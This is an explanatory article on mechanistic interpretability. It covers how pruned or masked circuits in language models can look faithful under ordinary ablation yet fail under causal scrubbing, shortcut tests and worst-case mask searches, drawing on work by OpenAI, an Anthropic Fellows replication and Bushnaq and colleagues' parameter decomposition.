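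The team then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they used gradient descent to learn a set of masks that minimised both the task loss and the number of components kept. They replaced the value of each removed component, at every position, with its mean over the pretraining data. The target loss was usually 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token.

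At the same target loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. In the necessity test, removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 edges. The first MLP layer produces one signal that marks opening quotes and another whose sign indicates the type of quote. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, which brings the type of quote to the end of the string.

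The strongest evidence for one of the circuits is that it led to a correct prediction about the unpruned model. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal. When the OpenAI team gave the full model long nested lists, it started closing them with a single bracket instead of two. A circuit that only reproduced the right answers on the pruning prompts would have given no reason to expect this mistake.

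The team edited this bracket circuit by hand, removing a few components that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They warn that this can hide several functions within one component. In one case, they checked for redundancy by replacing a removed signal with a linear function of the signal they kept. This raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 for setting the removed signal to zero, so most of the removed signal was redundant.

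### Causal scrubbing and the defence of mean ablation

The OpenAI team say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. Causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis about what each component represents. As *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* explains, it then makes two kinds of replacement:

- If a component matters, it receives its value from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.
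- If a component is supposed to be irrelevant, it receives its value from any other input.

If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely rise. For example, if a neuron only indicates the type of quote, its value on one double-quoted string should work just as well on another.

The OpenAI circuits meet the first condition on some tasks but not others. The team tested a similar condition by forcing every component to take one of only two values. This often worked, but some components carry more information than two values can represent. One component in the bracket circuit has different values outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The second condition requires that an irrelevant component be able to take other values besides its mean, and early experiments showed that this full condition was much harder to meet.

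Chan and colleagues criticised mean ablation for pushing a model into unusual states, affecting performance unpredictably, and removing variation that the model may need. The OpenAI team reply that unusual states matter only if the circuit depends on the removed components, and that even then they should harm performance much more often than they help. Unpredictable effects should also worsen scores on average, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The team rely on the necessity test to guard against the loss of needed variation.

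This defence works for an ablation that researchers choose without looking at the result, but it is weaker for one that a search has optimised. Even if only one in a billion combinations of removals helps, there are about 10²⁹² helpful combinations for 1,000 components, and gradient descent on the masks moves towards them. The necessity test gives limited protection because the circuit of B and D passes it.

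The team also had a practical reason for ablating with mean values instead of values from a matched prompt. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a component that copies the name has the same value in both. Patching between them leaves that value intact, so the circuit can omit the component without performing worse.

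According to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between hypotheses that always give the same outputs. A commenter replied that this depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. For example, if the hypothesis divides quicksort into steps but the model uses merge sort, the replacements made during causal scrubbing should break the model's performance.

### Testing the pruned circuits

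In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated much of OpenAI's work and then looked for signs that pruning had produced misleading circuits. The resulting post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, studied small two-layer models trained on simple stories. It used three tasks: matching a pronoun to a name, a simplified indirect-object task, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop.

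On the first two tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, as OpenAI had found. On the third task, only two of the three weight-sparse models did. The researcher used zero ablation rather than mean ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, so the experiments that follow do not test OpenAI's exact procedure.

In the ordinary pronoun task, "when leo ran to the beach," should continue with "he". The researcher made a nonsense version by changing the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05 nats, equivalent to a probability of at least 95%, using about 30 components, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task. The model does distinguish male from female names, but it had no reason to learn to follow them with these words, so the pruning must have created much of this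 behaviour.

In the original model, an attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit keeps this head but none of its query or key components, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value components it keeps are active almost only on names, so the head moves mostly information about the name. The circuit omits the attention pattern that the original model uses to locate the name.

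Some components behave differently once pruning has removed the others. One is negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the original model. That change could be fairly harmless, because the component seems to be higher for male names in both cases, and a constant shift might explain the difference. The change is harder to dismiss in the punctuation circuit, where one component separates questions from statements. In the original model, that component's value at the end of a sentence does not indicate whether the sentence is a question or a statement.

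The indirect-object prompts look like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The researcher pruned only on prompts where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit can succeed either by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers on new prompts where both people have the same gender.

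When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model got 81% of these prompts right and 89% of the original prompts. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0 on same-gender prompts, so they had evidently used the wrong rule.

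The post concludes that the full model must use the correct rule. That is mostly convincing, but the second name may also have a small influence on the model, which would help on opposite-gender prompts and hurt on same-gender ones. If so, the pruned circuit relies entirely on what is only a minor influence in the full model. Including same-gender prompts in the search would rule out this shortcut, but not others that the prompts allow.

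Normalisation amplifies what remains in a pruned model. When the researcher froze normalisation at its original scale, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which suggests that the amplification had been helping them. Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful, as it improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in a smaller one. The researcher warns that the settings chosen for each model may explain this difference.

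The researcher also ranked components by how much damage their removal did to the full model, then checked how many of the top 20 were in each circuit. Every circuit contained few of them. This test resembles removing A in the example above, but the researcher was unsure how to interpret the result, because many of the missing components were active on nearly every input and may only have kept activations at a normal level.

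### Masks on random networks

The post also cites two earlier studies of image recognition in which similar masks made networks with random weights perform well. Those networks had learned nothing before the search, so the ability must have come from the choice of what to remove.

A commenter compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large random network contains small subnetworks that train well on their own. The commenter argued that anyone who looks through enough random pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but the screw's shape may still reveal something about its purpose. The author replied that the lottery ticket hypothesis involves training the subnetwork's weights, whereas the studies cited in the post left the weights random. The commenter conceded the point.

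A circuit found in a trained model may be correct even if the search also succeeds on random networks. But a low loss is weak evidence for the circuit unless the same search does much worse on a network without the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a dead salmon's brain scan appeared to show responses to human emotions because the analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

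The test applies the same method to B randomised versions of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For pruning, circuit size at a fixed loss would be a better score than the loss itself, because a large enough random network might reach any target loss. In a rough comparison of this kind, the real task needed about a third as many components as the nonsense task.

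### Replies to the critique

A commenter who appears to have worked on the OpenAI paper welcomed the post and called the evidence of changed roles "very crisp". They were surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because OpenAI's experiments had generally found the opposite. They also wanted to see the tests repeated on models without normalisation.

Another commenter had seen similar problems in circuits from parameter decomposition. The commenter argued that in a very large network, a search can get almost any result from a few components by choosing removals whose effects cancel out. The commenter proposed testing many partial combinations of removals, including the most damaging ones, instead of completely removing everything outside the circuit.

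The author attributes the results to a problem with the pruning method, not with weight-sparse training. The author adds that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though matching a pronoun to a name would then have taken about 100 components. The successful prediction about long lists suggests that at least one OpenAI circuit captured part of the model's real computation.

The author expected attribution graphs, which trace a model's answer through learned features, to be more faithful. These graphs often use cross-layer transcoders, small networks that imitate the model's MLP layers. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, the transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output.

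### Many circuits for the same task

Even when the search isn't misleading, the usual tests may not single out one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that the available evidence allows only one. It used networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither approach reliably led to a single explanation.

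*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in GPT-2. The researchers searched for an indirect-object circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. One circuit had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. With all edges outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the incorrect one on 100% of prompts.

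Chen and colleagues' necessity test casts doubt on their conclusion that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, although all of the other circuit remained in place except the 96 edges the two share. If the circuits were independent mechanisms, the model should have kept most of its ability. Both circuits may depend on the shared edges, or each may work only when the rest of the model is off. Restoring the shared edges and retesting the model would help to distinguish these explanations.

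They also ran the search 20 times. The resulting circuits averaged more than 99% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone still gave more than 90% accuracy, and just three of them gave 86.7%.

The three-edge circuit runs from the input through the first MLP layer to the values of L10.h7, and from there to the output. This is surprising because L10.h7 is a negative name mover, so it suppresses the name it attends to. The circuit includes nothing to direct the head's attention, so the head probably attends equally to every token. In the sentence about Mary and John, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would suppress "John" more, which would give the right answer without any of the name movers.

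Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling if the edges form a simple chain, because removing one should be enough to stop the signal. When Chen and colleagues ran separate searches on prompts with different name orders, they also found good circuits that contained none of the three edges.

Many circuits may match the model's output because different sets of numbers can have nearly the same sum. Suppose 40 edges each add something to a logit difference, and the possible totals range from −20 to 20. About 1.1 trillion possible circuits then fall into 4,000 intervals of width 0.01, an average of about 275 million per interval. If the circuits must also match on two more unrelated prompts, the average falls to about 17 for each combination of intervals. Adding a fourth prompt lowers it to far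 less than one.

GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges in this kind of analysis, so by the same rough count, narrowing the candidates to one circuit would take about 2,700 unrelated measurements. Prompts from a single template are closely related, so they provide much less information. An accuracy test is also far looser than a requirement to match within 0.01, because it requires only that the right name score higher.

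### Tests that narrow the set

More demanding tests can rule out many of these circuits. Chen and colleagues tried another search method with two goals, either getting the task right or matching the full model's distribution over next tokens. For the indirect-object task, the two least similar circuits had an edge overlap of 0.06 under the first goal and 0.34 under the second.

They suggest that matching the whole distribution makes the search look more stable than it is, because it keeps edges that are unrelated to the task. But the extra agreement may be useful evidence for anyone who wants to explain the model, and not just find a way to do the task, because it comes from requiring the circuit to reproduce more of what the model does.

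Changing individual components can further narrow the set of candidate circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this for the OR case, where components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1. A circuit containing A, B or both reproduces the model's output, and choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. But if the input is 0 and researchers set A to 1, the model outputs 1, while a circuit containing only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both remains.

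When at least one candidate circuit matches the model perfectly, adding tests of this kind can shrink the set of perfect candidates but not enlarge it. In a large model, it is hard to know which components to change, because redundant pathways may operate only on some inputs.

The series *Which Circuit is it?* applies such tests to a very small network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each, that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In *how far can observation take us*, several circuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. Adding noise or using much larger input values did not clearly favor one of them. When the researchers trained the network without noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another on larger ones.

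*Poking and editing the circuits* changed neurons inside the network instead. Changes within the normal range slightly favoured one circuit. Extreme changes to neurons inside the circuit revealed little, probably because those neurons had reached their maximum output. Extreme changes outside it broke the match with every circuit, including the best one.

The completeness and independence scores in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then separated the leading circuit from the others more clearly, but they did not separate versions of it that differ only in their connections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that when several explanations fit, researchers report all of them instead of picking one.

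## Removing unneeded parts in every combination

The usual sufficiency test switches off everything outside a circuit and checks whether the circuit still works. A stricter test is based on the idea that if the outside parts are unneeded, removing any subset of them, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) set out this requirement for pieces of a model's weights and tested it in a toy model by removing random combinations of inactive pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues expressed the same requirement in their 2026 study of a small language model, saying that every set of components that includes the important ones should be enough to produce the model's output. With only 20 parts outside the circuit, there are about a million such sets, not counting partial removals.

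### Two parts that cancel

Suppose a model's output is 2 + 3a − 3b, where a and b are the strengths of two parts. Each strength is 1 normally and 0 after removal.

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing both parts at once changes nothing, so the usual test marks both as unneeded. But removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so under the stricter requirement both count as important, and a circuit has to include them.

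The misleading pronoun circuit in the previous section also fails this requirement. That invented model had five components, and the search kept B and D, which chose the right pronoun when A, C and E were off. When C was on, B and D favoured "she" after every name. Only three of the eight ways to switch A, C and E on or off gave the right pronoun after both names.

But the circuit containing only A fails too, even though A alone determines the model's answer. With B on and C off, the log-odds of "he" are +6 after a man's name and 0 after a woman's. Removing any single component from the full model changes the output, so no circuit smaller than the whole model meets the stricter demand.

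The result depends on what counts as one part. B and C always add up to zero, and so do D and E. If researchers treated each pair as a single component, they could remove either pair, or any fraction of it, without effect, and A alone would pass. Bushnaq and colleagues face this problem because they test rank-one subcomponents before grouping them into larger components. They note that this makes their test stricter than necessary, and they don't know whether it causes problems in practice.

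### From fully off to fully on

Parameter decomposition expresses the demand through the masks introduced earlier:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here g is the subcomponent's causal importance, and r is any number from 0 to 1.

| Causal importance g | Mask if r = 0 | Mask if r = 0.5 | Mask if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting every r to 0 gives the plain masks described earlier, which remove as much as the importances allow. Setting every r to 1 restores every subcomponent to full strength. The usual sufficiency test compares only these two settings, while the stricter test covers every combination of r values between 0 and 1.

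Bushnaq and colleagues also give a mask to each matrix's remainder, the small part that the subcomponents don't reproduce, with g fixed at 0. If a decomposition left needed computation in the remainder, turning the remainder down would change the output and worsen the decomposition's score.

### Random masks

Nobody can test every combination of r values, because there are infinitely many. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples them at random. One training step works like this:

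1. Run the original model on some inputs and save its outputs.
2. Use the causal-importance network to predict g for every subcomponent on each input.
3. Draw a separate r for each subcomponent, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
4. Calculate the masks, multiply each subcomponent by its mask, and add the results to get new weight matrices.
5. Run the model with these matrices and measure how far its outputs are from the saved ones.
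6. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce that distance.

Without the penalty on high importances, the network could set every g to 1. Every mask would then be 1 and the distance would be zero, but the network would not have identified any removable parts. One random draw per step was enough because training takes many steps.

Random masks are a milder test than they may seem. When thousands of subcomponents have g = 0, their random masks average about 0.5, so the unneeded parts almost always run at roughly half their total strength. Draws that turn nearly all of them off are extremely rare, as are draws that turn on most of those pushing one way and turn off most of those pushing the other way. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, cross-entropy was 2.84 nats under random masks, compared with 2.94 when every subcomponent with an importance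 of 0 was removed.

An average over random draws can also miss a severe failure. If the output breaks only when ten particular masks are all below 0.1, random draws will trigger the failure about once in 10 billion attempts.

### Searching for the worst masks

In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the most damaging masks and called the extended method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The search uses gradient ascent, which is the usual training procedure run in the opposite direction, so that it increases the error:

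1. Give every r a starting value.
2. Run the masked model and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's.
3. Calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each r would change the divergence.
4. Move each r in the direction that increases the divergence.
5. Reset any r below 0 to 0 and any r above 1 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

In the two-part example, suppose g = 0 for both parts, so a and b equal their r values. Let the damage be the squared change in the output, and let each step move r by 0.05 times the gradient.

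| Steps taken | a | b | Output | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 3.68 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 |

The second step would have taken a to 1.28 and b to −0.28, so the search resets them to 1 and 0, which is one of the two worst settings. However, if a and b had both started at exactly 0.5, the gradient would have been zero and neither would have moved. A search that finds no damaging masks therefore doesn't prove that none exist.

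VPD's training gives equal weight to the errors under random and worst-case masks. Starting a new search for worst-case masks on every batch of text would be slow, so training carries the r values over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch. The decomposition might learn to keep this long-running search among masks that cause little error, so Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search for each batch when they evaluate the result.

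Another decomposition was trained without the worst-case masks. It worked with random masks, but a search could still find masks that made the model's predictions worse than chance.

For small networks, researchers can replace the search with a proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses verification software on small image classifiers to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the model's, whatever values the components outside the circuit take across a whole region of inputs. Across four image datasets, only 33–63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard. Circuits built with the verifier always met it and were about the same size.

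The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, adding components can never break a circuit that passes. This is because the permitted replacement values include the component's normal value, so the proof already covers leaving the component on. However, finding one verified circuit took from about three minutes to an hour and a half, compared with less than a second for the ordinary search, and current verifiers can't handle large language models.

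### The princess and her crown

After "The princess lost", the small language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this single prediction. They left the subcomponents unchanged and learned new causal importances, rewarding a high probability for "her" and penalising importances above zero.

They did this once with plain masks, which left six subcomponents, and once with a mixture of random and worst-case masks, which left 150. They then tested both circuits under all three kinds of mask.

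| Masks used in the test | Probability of "her", 6-part circuit | Probability of "her", 150-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Worst-case | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand. Four subcomponents form a path that carries the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost" through attention in layer 3. The other two respond to the verb "lost" in layer 2 and make an object pronoun more likely. With plain masks, the circuit also predicts "her" after the similar prompt "The lady lost".

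Worst-case masks show that the circuit depends on what the other parts are doing. Its six parts favour "her", but they can't suppress the pathways that favour other words if the search leaves those pathways on and removes whatever normally counteracts them. Testing only with plain masks might suggest that the six parts produce "her" and the others only interfere. Random masks support that conclusion on the original prompt, though they lower the probability of "her" to 0.275 on the "lady" prompt.

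Pruning with random masks alone didn't solve the problem. It gave a circuit of 14 subcomponents, which also fell below 0.0005 under worst-case masks.

The results for "The prince lost his crown" were similar. The full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. A circuit of 160 subcomponents gives it 1.000 with plain masks, 0.998 with random masks and 0.383 with worst-case masks. Of the 150 subcomponents in the "her" circuit, 95 appear at the same positions in this one. Plain masks again left only six subcomponents, which failed under worst-case masks. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran those six on the princess prompt, the output was "his", which suggests the male pronoun is the default unless something counteracts it.

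Some of the difference in size between the circuits comes from the penalty on importances, which was 1.0 for the six-part "her" circuit and 0.09 for the 150-part one. A weaker penalty leaves more parts in place. The bracket-closing prompt "< u , v" offers a fairer comparison. With the penalty at 0.1, plain masks left 14 subcomponents for the prediction after "v", while random and worst-case masks left 162 for the same bracket after "u". The two predictions are at different positions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

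The 0.443 figure also calls for some caution because the searches took only four steps, both when pruning the larger circuit and when testing the smaller one. A longer search might find masks that make the larger circuit fail. Bushnaq and colleagues take the fall from 0.586 to 0.443 as a sign that even 150 parts don't capture the whole computation.

The larger circuit also doesn't match the model under plain masks, where it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, compared with the model's 0.586. The pruning rewarded a high probability for "her", so it did not penalise exceeding the model's value. Researchers can also prune for a match with the model's whole distribution at that position, which would penalise this overshoot.

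### Longer searches break the decomposition

Worst-case masks can also break the decomposition that these circuits come from. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the decomposition on 128 sequences of 512 tokens, using every subcomponent's original causal importance and increasingly long searches for these masks.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
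| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Giving every token equal probability would account for at most about 10.8 nats, so at 160 steps the masked model is much worse than that. It gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model, even though the search can fully remove only subcomponents that the decomposition marked as unneeded.

At 20 steps the damage is much milder, and text generated under these masks is not entirely nonsensical. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at 20 steps and clearly not robust at 160 or more. They expect better training could make it substantially more robust, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal.

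### Adding up small interference

An unrestricted search can break a circuit that most researchers would consider correct. Theoretical models suggest that a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons by letting circuits share neurons. Circuits that aren't in use on a given input still add a little interference to the output. This is normally harmless because interference in opposite directions cancels out.

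Suppose 1,000 unused parts each change a logit by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards.

| Masks on the unused parts | Typical change in the logit |
|---|---|
| All on | 0 |
| All off | 0 |
| Random | About 0.09 in either direction |
| Worst-case | 5 |

The worst-case search keeps the 500 parts that push a logit up and removes the 500 that push it down. The resulting change of 5 in the logit could easily reverse a prediction, even though none of these parts has a real role in making it. The problem grows with the number of unused parts, because the worst-case change increases in proportion to that number, while the random change increases only with its square root.

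In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues address this by requiring the search to use the same r values for every sequence in a batch. Interference differs from one input to the next, so masks that exploit it on one sequence should have little effect on the others. A real flaw in the decomposition would cause damage on many sequences at once. In the invented example, if each part is equally likely to push the logit up or down on each input, masks chosen to raise the average logit over 100 inputs would raise it by only about 0.4.

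This restriction also fits how researchers would use a decomposition. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, they would remove the same subcomponents for every input. They would need to know whether the edited model still behaves normally on other subjects. Researchers are unlikely to edit a model with a mask tuned to the interference in one sentence.

The "her" circuit comes from a single prompt, so the masks can't be shared across a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues instead let the search set masks only for subcomponents that had a causal importance above zero on the prompt before pruning. All the others get random masks. This prevents the search from adding up interference from thousands of inactive subcomponents, though it can still tune the masks it controls to that one prompt.

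Sharing masks doesn't fully remove the problem either. The decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, so a long search has many values to fit to 128 sequences. The divergence of 40 nats at 320 steps could reflect real flaws, interference that happens to line up across those sequences, or both. Applying the same masks to new text would help separate the two. If the divergence stayed high, the flaw would be systematic. If it fell sharply, the search would have mostly fitted its masks to the batch. Bushnaq and colleagues say they would ideally use one set of masks for the whole dataset, but that this would take too much computation during training.

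### How much robustness is enough

Some robustness is essential, because a decomposition can pass the plain test without describing the model at all. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme case in which each training input has its own invented set of weights, which produces the right output on that input and is marked as important only there. One last piece, never marked as important, makes everything sum to the original weights.

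With plain masks, this decomposition reproduces every training output perfectly because only the weights invented for the current input are on. But it is a lookup table and would be useless on new inputs. Requiring the output to stay the same whichever combination of unneeded parts is removed rules it out, because leaving on the weights invented for other inputs would change the output.

Requiring that unneeded parts be removable in every combination also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents accounts for the model's output on one prompt and another set does so on a second. If both sets meet the requirement, the two together still give the right output on both prompts. Researchers could then build up from single predictions to whole behaviours. Without the requirement, each explanation might hold only while the parts used in the others are off.

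Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness this takes. They suggest choosing the level based on which removals researchers expect to make and which inputs they care about. On this view, unused circuits slightly influence the output, so a description that leaves them out is mostly faithful, and the gain in brevity is usually worth the loss in faithfulness.

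That is sensible for someone planning a particular edit, but it gives no common standard for comparing circuits. A very strict test may not provide one either, because it can't show which circuit is better if they all fail by about the same amount. In older work, when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the cruder version of their indirect-object circuit did worse than the 26-head one, but their greedy search found similarly large gaps for both.

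Reporting the damage at several search lengths would avoid having to choose one. Two circuits of the same size could then be compared after 5, 20 and 80 search steps. The evidence would be stronger for the circuit that took more steps to break, even if both eventually failed.

### What this means for earlier circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem they found in the "her" circuits is likely to affect any method that finds a small circuit by masking parts of a large model without searching for the worst masks, which includes much of the published work on circuits. They are particularly doubtful about methods that learn a set of masks and then use those masks directly as the ablation, and they think such masks are very unlikely to pass a worst-case test.

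The direct evidence comes from one small model's predictions of "her", "his" and a closing bracket. In all three cases, the circuit pruned with plain masks failed under worst-case masks. Similarly, many image-classifier circuits found with one fixed replacement value failed when that value could vary. But the robust image-classifier circuits were no larger than the others, so a circuit that fails a strict test isn't necessarily missing many parts.

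Some earlier circuits might do better, because most earlier methods learned one set of masks for a whole collection of prompts, whereas the "her" circuit had to fit only one. A cancellation that works on one prompt will often fail on another, so a larger collection makes accidental solutions less likely. It doesn't rule them out, since pruning on many pronoun prompts in the previous section still produced circuits that used shortcuts.

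Many earlier circuits also consist of attention heads rather than subcomponents. The indirect-object circuit leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's heads, far fewer than the thousands of subcomponents outside the "her" circuit, so a search has less interference to add up. Running the worst-case search on published circuits, with masks shared across many prompts, would show how far the criticism applies to them.

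A circuit that fails under worst-case masks may still be partly right. The six subcomponents in the small "her" circuit correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main pathways in the 150-part circuit. One of them, in layer 3, passes on the information that the subject is female, and removing it from the full model changes the top prediction from "her" to "his". The small circuit therefore contains parts that the model uses, but it leaves out much of what the prediction depends on.
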